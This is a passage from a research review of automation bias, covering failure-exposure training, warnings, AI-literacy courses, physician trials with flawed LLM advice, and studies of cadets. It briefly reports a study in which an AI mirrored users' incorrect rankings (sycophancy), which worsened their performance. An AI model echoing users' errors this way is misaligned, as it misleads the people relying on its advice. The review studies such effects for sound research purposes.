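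Both of these experiments tested people soon after training. A later experiment tested 45 participants a week after training. They had trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task. For some, the aid was fully reliable; for others, it missed faults; and for others, it detected faults but misdiagnosed them. In the three-hour test, everyone met both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis.

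People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to go along with the wrong diagnosis, so their training had again not protected them against a different kind of failure. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than missed faults did.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, found a similar difference among people who had not seen the aid fail during training. Their participants also diagnosed faults in a simulated process. After several trials with perfect advice, the aid gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. Both failures made people less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

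A course with time for only one kind of staged failure should therefore probably use wrong recommendations, at least for diagnostic work of this sort. The choice may be different where the main danger is the aid missing a problem, such as a cancer that screening software fails to mark.

### How one failure affects trust and checking

The largest AutoCAMS experiment had 88 participants, again engineering students. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) first reported it in *Misuse of automation*, and it later became the second experiment in the paper by Manzey and colleagues. Only students who had passed a practical test of diagnosing faults by hand could take part. The researchers told every participant that AFIRA was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses.

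The researchers then randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. Two groups received a false diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other two did not. Within each pair, one group then saw five correct diagnoses and the other saw 20. Finally, everyone received a false diagnosis. The table shows how many students in each group followed it.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
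|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier false diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| One earlier false diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

This is the best direct evidence that encountering a wrong recommendation makes people less likely to follow another one, but the difference is only seven people. The researchers' statistical test gave a probability below 3% that chance alone would produce so large a difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 5%.

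Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who saw only five correct diagnoses in between. Among those who saw 20, three unexposed students and two exposed students followed the false diagnosis. The protection may have faded, or the pattern may be due to chance. The researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but groups of 22 are too small to show which explanation is right.

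Trust and behaviour changed in different ways. The students rated their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, an early failure sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even then, their trust stayed below that of students who had not yet seen a failure. Those students' trust rose at first, then fell to slightly below its starting level when AFIRA failed.

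Students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify AFIRA's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. The extra checking took no measurable extra time. The gap in checking showed no sign of closing over two hours, even though the exposed students' trust was recovering. An organisation that used trust ratings to decide when staff needed retraining could therefore misjudge how carefully they were checking.

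The experiment also showed why students accepted a wrong recommendation. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 students who accepted the false diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted AFIRA's diagnosis, but the flow was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA and followed it anyway, and that student could not give a clear reason.

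Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". They also found signs of it in their experiment with 56 students. Of the 18 who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading, but they spent no longer on each one than they had when AFIRA was right. The students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings did not fit. An instructor who only records whether trainees consulted the evidence would give many of the inattentive students full marks. Asking trainees what the evidence showed would be better.

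Almost none of these mistakes came from weighing the evidence badly. In AutoCAMS, the readings always clearly contradict a false diagnosis, so a student who takes them in can tell that it is wrong. Seeing the aid fail can therefore help students tell correct diagnoses from false ones simply by making them check the readings. It may help less in mammography, where a radiologist can study an image carefully and still be unsure whether the software is right.

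Practice at diagnosing faults by hand may also matter. Among students who had not met a false diagnosis before, the share who followed one was 20% in the experiment with 88 students, 43% in the one with 56 and 74% in the one by Bahner and colleagues. Only the experiment with the lowest rate required students to pass a practical test first. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments differed in other ways and none randomly assigned students to different amounts of practice. If practice does help, a course that teaches people to do the task unaided could be as useful as one that shows them the aid failing.

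### Whether exposure makes people reject correct advice

None of the reports on the AutoCAMS failure-exposure experiments compares how often exposed and warned students rejected correct diagnoses. Without that figure, nobody can calculate d′ or rule out that some students simply became more distrustful.

Even a small increase in wrong rejections could outweigh the benefit. Suppose an aid gives 100 diagnoses, of which five are wrong, and seeing the aid fail cuts the share of wrong diagnoses that trainees accept from 20.5% to 4.5%, as in the experiment with 88 students. That prevents 0.8 wrong acceptances on average. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, rejecting one more of the 95 correct diagnoses would do more harm than the training prevents.

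Doubt probably did not lead trainees to reject correct diagnoses in AutoCAMS, where a careful check confirms a correct diagnosis as clearly as it refutes a false one. In the experiment with 56 students, those who had only received a warning checked most of the necessary readings and still accepted nearly all of the correct diagnoses. Doubt is more likely to end in rejection where a check takes longer or is less conclusive.

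Two experiments published in 2026 give some idea of when seeing an aid fail might make people use it less. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. The aid tended either to miss collisions or to give false alarms, and the researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable.

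Trust fell by a similar amount in both cases, but people behaved differently. They acted on the aid's warnings more often when its usual error was to miss collisions, and were more willing to rely on its silence when its usual error was a false alarm. Both reactions are partly sensible, since a warning means less from an aid that often gives false ones. But people who respond to fewer alarms are likely to ignore some true ones too, so staged false alarms carry a risk of underreliance. The drawback of staged missed alarms is more likely to be the extra attention people give to watching for problems.

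The other experiment tested willingness to use generative AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. They randomly varied whether one, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then saw new diagrams and said how much they would pay for the chance to have the tool produce each one from their own prompt. They earned 50 cents for each success.

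If a participant expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate it had shown, the break-even price was that rate times 50 cents.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average offer | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more failures offered less, but they adjusted their offers by much less than the tool's performance justified, and they undervalued the most reliable version most. Dislike of risk and doubts about their own ability to write a good prompt may explain part of this. Participants made their offers before they saw any output, so the experiment measured how willing they were to use the tool, not whether they could recognise its mistakes.

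The result is still a reason for caution, because people who already hesitate to use a good tool may need to see it succeed more than to see it fail. This could apply to people like those Berger and colleagues studied, who accepted too little advice. An instructor would have to measure how trainees treat correct advice before deciding whether to stage failures.

Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the tool failed on simple diagrams or complex ones. They expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, but the average offers were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. A blatant mistake may reduce people's willingness to use a tool about as much as an understandable one. The experiment did not test which kind better teaches people to recognise other mistakes.

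### How far the results apply outside the simulator

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This seems to contradict the experiments that Manzey helped to run, but he and his colleagues later cited that review when they suggested that practical experience of failures could be useful in training. The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated. Failure exposure reduced errors in some of the AutoCAMS experiments, but some students who had experienced failures still missed faults or followed a false diagnosis.

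The time between training and the next failure is a bigger problem. The AutoCAMS experiments tested participants within hours of training, and the experiment with 45 participants tested them after a week. An officer or doctor might use a good aid for months before it makes a serious mistake, and that long run of correct advice could undo some of the training's effect. Singh, Tiwari and Singh found that highly reliable automation made participants more complacent in a flight simulation with 120 people who were not pilots. Training may therefore wear off fastest when people use the most reliable aids, which is also when they may need it most.

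The AutoCAMS participants were also unlike most users of military or medical aids. They were engineering students, mostly in their twenties, who had known the task for a few days and faced no real consequences if the simulated crew ran out of oxygen. Manzey and colleagues consider them fairly similar to industrial control room operators, but acknowledge that a few hours in a laboratory can't reproduce effects that build up over months or years. Experienced staff might check the aid's advice more because they understand the evidence better, or less because they have seen the aid succeed so often.

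AFIRA was simpler than many current AI systems. It gave a short diagnosis from a limited list of possible faults, and the participant could usually test that diagnosis with a few clicks. A language model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong recommendation, and the user may have no independent reading to compare it with. Seeing such a system fail might still make people more careful, but they would also need a way to check whether its next answer was right.

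Each AutoCAMS participant met only one or two false diagnoses after training, which is enough to compare groups but not to assess an individual reliably. A student who rejected the one false diagnosis may have been good at spotting mistakes or may have been lucky. To certify a particular officer or doctor, an organisation would need to give each person many more wrong recommendations, mixed with correct ones. Choosing how often the aid should fail is difficult, because frequent failures would teach trainees to expect a worse aid than the one they will use.

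## Trials of warnings, courses and practice cases

In the AutoCAMS experiments, telling students that the aid could fail protected them less than letting them see it fail. But instruction is much cheaper than a simulator, and many users of decision aids will get only a briefing, a short course or a set of practice cases.

The older research seems to disagree about whether instruction works. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. But Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, cite a flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who had learned about the bias did better than a control group. The details of that simulation remove much of the contradiction.

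### Telling people about automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment, which the group later published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Of the 144 students who took part, 96 worked in pairs and 48 worked alone. They steered an aircraft symbol with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for dangerous readings. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. It missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

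All the students heard that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the map and gauges were always right. The rest of their training varied.

| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges | 3.84 |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| They must check every instruction, and people tend to rely too much on such aids, which leads to two kinds of error that they can avoid | 2.59 |

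Students who learned about the bias made a third fewer commission errors than those with the normal training, but no kind of training had a measurable effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" added to each on-screen instruction made a measurable difference to either kind of error.

The benefit of explaining the bias is less certain than the report suggests. The report gives a test statistic of 12.80, but its own averages and standard deviations, with 32 crews or solo students in each training group, imply a value of about 3.8. On those figures, chance would rarely produce the gap between students who learned about the bias and those with normal training, but it could quite easily produce the gap between students who learned about the bias and those who only had to check. The experiment is fair evidence that a full briefing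 helps, but it doesn't establish that explaining the psychology adds much to a firm instruction to check.

The review and the experiment are compatible because instruction reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Even the best-briefed students followed 43% of the automation's wrong instructions. The participants in this experiment were students, but the group's parallel study of professional pilots, all in two-person crews, found that automation bias persisted there too.

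A likely reason for the difference between the two kinds of error is that a wrong instruction gives the user something to check. When the aid misses an event, nothing on the screen prompts a check, so the student has to keep watching the gauges while steering. Telling students to do this in a briefing doesn't increase the attention they have for both tasks.

The students also seemed to know that the aid was fallible. In an earlier experiment in the same report, students with the aid thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they still followed an average of 3.92 out of six wrong instructions rather than checking the gauges.

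Another of Skitka's experiments supports this reading. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft with one failing engine. The computer and the gauges indicated different engines, and the students had to decide which to shut down. They made this choice 18 times and were told each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Most chose whichever source was more reliable, and on average they showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look at other evidence, not because they see it and dismiss it. In AutoCAMS, too, students who followed a false diagnosis had rarely taken in the evidence against it.

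A briefing should therefore work to the extent that it changes what people look at. Skitka did not report how often students in each training group ignored correct instructions, so the experiment cannot show whether the briefing also caused underreliance.

### More checking without better decisions

Kupfer and colleagues tested a warning in personnel selection and found that it can increase checking without improving the decision. Their 93 participants, nine in ten full-time students, acted as human resources staff. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated how well each suited the post. The researchers built three errors into each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title.

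The researchers randomly gave participants one of three sets of instructions. The control group read a basic description of the dashboard. The warned group also read how the AI produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

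In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detail about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds. But they chose no better, picking an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants in each task. The control group picked 4.10 in the first task and 4.46 in the second, and chance could explain these differences.

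One reason may be that the warned group did its extra reading in the second task in the chatbot transcripts, while the evidence of the dashboard's errors was in the applicants' profiles. The tasks were also easy, which left little room for improvement. Even so, the warned group rated their own decisions at 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72 in the control group. Asking staff whether they now made better decisions would therefore have been a misleading way to evaluate this warning.

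The notice about responsibility had no measurable effect on checking or choices, although people who read it reported feeling more responsible. This matters for employers who hope to meet a duty of human oversight by reminding staff that the decision is theirs. Kupfer and colleagues note that people in experiments already expect to be evaluated, which could have hidden an effect. They also cite research suggesting that holding people accountable for how they decide works better than holding them accountable for the outcome.

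Telling people to distrust an AI can make their decisions worse. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports a 2025 study by two of its members, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images with advice from an AI, which the researchers deliberately made worse during the experiment, so some distrust was increasingly justified. Calls for scepticism still did not improve performance, and tended to worsen it.

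*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to plausible but false output from AI. The review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. In a study by Kıyak and colleagues, for example, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

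Telling people where an AI tends to fail looked more promising. Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of a system's typical errors in three kinds of task, which helped them detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues caution that the evidence for such targeted information is still limited.

Signal detection theory suggests why the two kinds of message would differ. A warning that an AI can make mistakes applies equally to every recommendation, so on its own it can only raise the acceptance threshold. A radiologist who learns that a program often misreads dense breast tissue has a reason to doubt some of its recommendations more than others, which improves discrimination between correct and incorrect ones. A general warning can still help indirectly if it leads people to check evidence that shows whether a recommendation is correct, as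 the readings in AutoCAMS did.

### AI-literacy lessons compared with no lesson

AI-literacy courses usually go beyond a warning by explaining how the technology works. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 compared people who had received such teaching with people who had not.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students to a control group or to a group that read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

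*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active lesson on 274 American adults. The trained group played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated model answers, and chose between responses according to a reward, with a score that rose or fell. The lesson also included examples of manipulation and had participants generate persuasive messages. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then met an AI agent that tried to persuade them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or book a particular hotel.

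*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) examined a two-hour workshop for middle-school pupils, who later used a language model for science tasks. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 pupils attended the workshop and 40 did not. The workshop covered how language models work, why they produce false or biased answers and why they tend to agree with the user. Pupils also learned habits such as adding context to a prompt and asking follow-up questions.

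| Study | Effect on wrong or harmful advice | Effect on correct or harmless advice |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | No significant fall in acceptance; students followed it 52.1% of the time | Students rejected more of it |
| Fan and colleagues | Fewer people handed over money for no stated cause | Fewer people donated or booked the suggested hotel |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | Trained pupils judged more accurately whether answers were correct | Included in the same measure |

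The trial by Puppart and Aru is the clearest case of training that causes underreliance. According to the University of Warwick's summary, students who had read the text under-relied on accurate advice more than the others did, and their overreliance did not fall significantly. Taken literally, this means the text made them worse at telling good advice from bad. It may instead have made them slightly more suspicious of all advice, with a fall in overreliance too small to detect, but that would not be healthy scepticism either.

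Half of the aid's recommendations in the test were wrong. A text like this could do more damage in a hospital with accurate software, where most of the advice that people reject is correct.

In the study by Fan and colleagues, the odds that the AI would persuade a participant were 42% lower in the trained group, but this estimate is imprecise and the data are compatible with almost no effect. The persuasion rate was lower in the trained group in all three scenarios, which suggests that training made people more resistant in general rather than better at judging which requests to resist. Among participants who gave money, the trained group gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the agent with no stated cause ($43 against $61), which points instead towards better judgement. But these averages exclude everyone who gave nothing, and training may have affected who gave.

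The lesson reduced trust no more than the video did. On a seven-point scale, trust fell from 5.13 to 4.70 in the trained group and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group. The trained group was still harder to persuade, so trust ratings were a poor guide to behaviour, as in AutoCAMS.

The workshop for pupils had the most encouraging result, because judging whether an answer is correct is close to discrimination. Trained pupils also asked follow-up questions more often (in 59% of cases against 28%) and were more likely to reject vague prompts. Pupils' confidence about AI did not predict how well they used it. The gains were modest, and the study describes the workshop as introducing habits in the short term, not producing stable expertise.

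Unlike Puppart and Aru's text, the workshop taught pupils things to do. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* recommends that lessons cover practical skills as well as facts about AI, and that researchers test pupils' behaviour as well as asking them what they have learned. A student who reads that ChatGPT predicts likely words may be no better able to tell whether its answer to a puzzle is right. Asking it to explain a step at least gives the student something to examine. The studies differ in too many other ways, including the pupils' ages and the tasks, to show that the practical teaching explains their different results.

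### Training in prompting

Unlike the output of an air-defence radar, a language model's advice is shaped by the user's own words. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis may get back an argument for it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied conversations in which people worked on a ranking problem with an AI. Errors that users introduced spread into the AI's answers, which worsened both its feedback and the users' final performance.

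An intervention in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice users received because the AI copied their incorrect rankings less directly, though some errors still spread into its answers. Training can thus improve the advice people receive without making them better at judging it. People who ask for an AI's opinion before revealing their own also get a more independent second view. The two-step tests of reliance cannot measure this benefit when the advice is fixed in advance.

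Prompting lessons may also carry a risk. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues include in their review, management consultants at Boston Consulting Group received tasks that the AI could do well and a task that was beyond its abilities but did not look much harder. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to prompting. On the task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants with access to it were right less often than those without, and those who had received the introduction did worst.

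The lesson may have made those consultants more inclined to use the tool or more confident in its answers. It taught them how to get better output, but the task required them to notice that the output was wrong. Many courses combine prompting with critical evaluation, and the two parts could have opposite effects.

### Physicians after a 20-hour course

The lessons described so far were all brief. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI, reports a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

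Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult ordinary diagnostic resources and a recommendation from GPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three reviewers, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

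Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the flawed advice did not affect the other three, the score on the cases with errors fell by about 23 points, or 28 after adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.

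The trial shows that a substantial bias can remain after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced that bias. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points instead of 14, the course prevented nearly half of the harm, but if they would also have lost 14, it prevented none.

Like Dratsch's mammography experiment, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so the gap may combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Because the reviewers scored the quality of reasoning, the result cannot be converted into rates of overreliance and underreliance.

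The same group's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), varied what physicians saw on the screen rather than their training. The researchers recruited 72 physicians with AI training, all of whom could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

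Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups had AI training, so the cues provided a benefit that the training had not. The 2025 trial found a 14-point loss, but it used a different language model and compared physicians who received errors with physicians who received only unaltered advice. In the 2026 trial both groups received the errors. The two results therefore don't show that the cues recovered half of the earlier loss.

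The result is weaker evidence for interface design over training than it first seems. Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the traffic light gave them new evidence about each case, much as a second opinion would, which helped them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. Its value depends on the three models making different mistakes from ChatGPT. If all four had learned the same error from similar medical texts, the light would show green for a wrong diagnosis and might make it more convincing. The trial also tested the two cues together, so the traffic light may account for all of the effect or only part of it.

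Showing people more material does not necessarily help them judge an AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They followed 67.8% of correct advice and 56.2% of wrong advice with one display, and 77.4% and 64.6% with another. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguish correct from wrong advice, of about 0.3 for the first display and 0.4 for the second, both very low.

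Neither of the physician trials shows whether training is worth its cost once good cues are available. To find out, researchers would need to compare four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with and without the cues. Untrained physicians might benefit just as much from a traffic light, in which case a hospital could spend less on courses, or they might follow the colours as uncritically as they would have followed the original recommendation.

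### Practice on worked cases

Practice cases can teach people where a particular system goes wrong. The learner makes a decision with the AI's help, finds out the right answer, and gradually learns which cases the system handles badly. This resembles failure exposure in a simulator, but it teaches the pattern of errors as well as the fact that they happen.

Some early tutorials taught people the patterns a model had found in its data, to help them make better judgements themselves. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) used a model that detected fake hotel reviews, partly from the words they contained. Participants found the training useful, but many could not see why a given word suggested a fake review. They trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. Adding guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly change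 their trust.

A model may rely on a real pattern that makes no sense to a person, who then can't judge when the pattern will fail. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues at MIT therefore taught people about the model's reliability instead of its reasons. In their earlier work, which MIT News describes, a teaching phase gradually introduced people to an AI through examples, so they could see its strengths and weaknesses for themselves. Such lessons normally depend on experts who write the material for a particular use.

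Their later system, also covered by MIT News, automates this. It compares decisions that people and the AI have made on the same task and looks for groups of similar cases in which people trusted the AI when they should not have (overreliance) or ignored it when it was right (underreliance). It describes each group as a rule in plain language, then gives the learner practice cases with feedback. Practice improved people's accuracy on an image-recognition task but was less useful for answering questions. People who received recommendations about when to trust the AI but no practice did worse.

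That last result suggests that cues and training may depend on each other. Qazi's physicians all had some training before they saw the traffic light, and people without any might have benefited less from it.

Practice in finding a system's faults can also go wrong. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether people would rely on an AI more appropriately after a debugging exercise in which they critically examined its performance. The exercise did not make their reliance more appropriate. It made them rely on the AI less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early. A debugging exercise directs attention to what is broken, so people may come away with too low an opinion of the system as a whole.

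The study builds on earlier lessons in machine-learning literacy. In 2022, Chiang and Yin tested how such lessons affect the way people with no technical background rely on machine-learning models. Fan and colleagues class Chiang and Yin's lessons as static teaching material. A general lesson does not go out of date when a supplier updates its model, whereas hospitals or armed forces that buy frequently updated software would have to keep revising a tutorial on a system's particular errors.

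All these tutorials also depend on someone knowing the right answer to each practice case. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) point out that in social work, criminal justice and healthcare, there is often no single outcome that can be used to check both the AI's prediction and the worker's decision. A child-protection tool might estimate the chance that a court will later remove a child from home, while the worker who takes a call about the child has to decide whether the family needs a visit now. If the worker disagrees with the score, later records may not show whether the worker was right.

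For such work, Kawakami and colleagues propose a standard called "critical use". It concerns how a person reaches a decision, particularly whether they weigh the AI's prediction against what they know and the AI doesn't. In a randomised online experiment on screening reports of child maltreatment, they tested whether practice could teach this. Participants, who were new to the work, went through many practice cases quickly and with nothing at stake. They came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers, and drew on written accounts of the families, which the AI had not seen.

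Unusually, the experiment taught people to use the information that best justifies overruling an accurate aid. But resembling experienced workers is a good result only if those workers are right, and experience did not guarantee that in the mammography experiment. Comparing trainees with experienced workers also gives an instructor no simple score for overreliance or underreliance. A police service could face the same difficulty with software that predicts reoffending, because later arrests depend partly on where officers chose to look.

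## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Most people in the trials of warnings and courses were students or physicians, but researchers have also studied how soldiers, officers and cadets respond to AI advice on military tasks. These experiments compared different groups of people or kinds of advice. They did not compare trained people with untrained ones, so any conclusion about training is an inference.

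### How reliance varies with knowledge of AI

The largest experiment on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), used civilians. It asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. Participants first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the identifying features hidden.

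After most of these answers, participants received a recommendation and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, whether it came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether that adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

The researchers then scored each participant's background in AI by combining familiarity (how much the person had heard or read about AI), experience (programming, and use of applications that the person recognised as AI) and knowledge (two quiz questions). The table shows their statistical model's predictions of how often people would switch after AI advice.

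| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, people with no background in AI are slightly averse to it, those with a limited background rely on it too much, and those with the most background come closest to relying on it appropriately. In the raw data, switching peaked near the average score, so the people most inclined to switch were ordinary members of the public.

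Short courses could therefore do harm. A recruit who knows nothing about AI and attends an afternoon's introduction might move from the low end of the curve to its peak, becoming more willing to accept AI advice without learning to see its limits. The consultants who did worst after a brief introduction to prompting fit this pattern, but Puppart and Aru's students do not, because reading about ChatGPT made them reject more correct advice.

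The curve cannot prove that courses have this effect, because it compares different people at a single moment. People who follow AI news may differ from people who have never heard of AI in other ways, such as curiosity about technology or willingness to change their minds. The researchers adjusted for age, education, gender and several other factors, but could not adjust for every such difference.

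The effect of a course might also depend on what it teaches. Switching rose most steeply with familiarity, which mainly reflects how much people have heard about AI. It rose much less with knowledge, and the people who knew most switched least. A lesson on how AI systems fail is closer to what the quiz tested than to what people hear in the news, so it may be less risky than the combined curve suggests. However, the top of the knowledge curve is based on only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions correctly.

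Switching is also an imperfect measure of overreliance, because some people who switch are rightly accepting a correction. Horowitz and Kahn came closer to measuring judgement with the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than causing one. Among people who had scored below 60% in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. If AI education caused that improvement, it could be valuable even for people who switched just as often as before.

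People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who had misidentified all five practice aircraft switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had identified all five correctly.

### West Point cadets and the public

Lauren Kahn, who also led the study of Patriot and Aegis, later repeated the experiment with future army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course to take part for a small amount of course credit. The public group were respondents to the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

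Both groups identified aircraft from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In the five easier rounds, the visible features were enough to determine the answer, so a participant could in principle tell when a recommendation was wrong. The researchers based their main comparison on these rounds and counted only the AI's advice.

Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. By the researchers' count, the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. The researchers concluded that cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

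The cadets also responded more than the public to information about how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public switched at almost the same rate, 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. Overall switching rates are higher in the paper's summary table, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the gap between the groups is similar.

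Officers have good reason to consider how an adviser was tested, since they could hardly decide when to accept its advice otherwise. In this experiment, though, paying attention to the description of the adviser could not help cadets choose better, because the researchers randomised it separately from whether the advice was correct. In the field, test results would help only if they were accurate and relevant to the mission. An officer could still trust a thoroughly tested system too much in conditions the tests never covered.

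Cadets were both more enthusiastic about AI and more wary of it than the public. Kahn and colleagues scored each of several statements by subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. Cadets scored higher than the public on finding AI exciting (79.5 against 61.6) and on finding it dangerous (36.2 against 16.2). On the statement that AI is generally more accurate than humans, cadets scored −6.9 and the public 26.6. Despite these differences, the two groups had similar averages on an overall index of trust in AI, 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public.

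### What the percentages count

Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of the 516 easier trials with AI advice (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Both totals include trials where the advice was correct, about half of them, and where this mistake was therefore impossible.

Kahn and colleagues also analysed the trials with wrong advice separately. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The ratio between the groups is about the same, but these figures give a better idea of the danger when an aid makes a mistake. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than the public's, but the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 19% to 81%.

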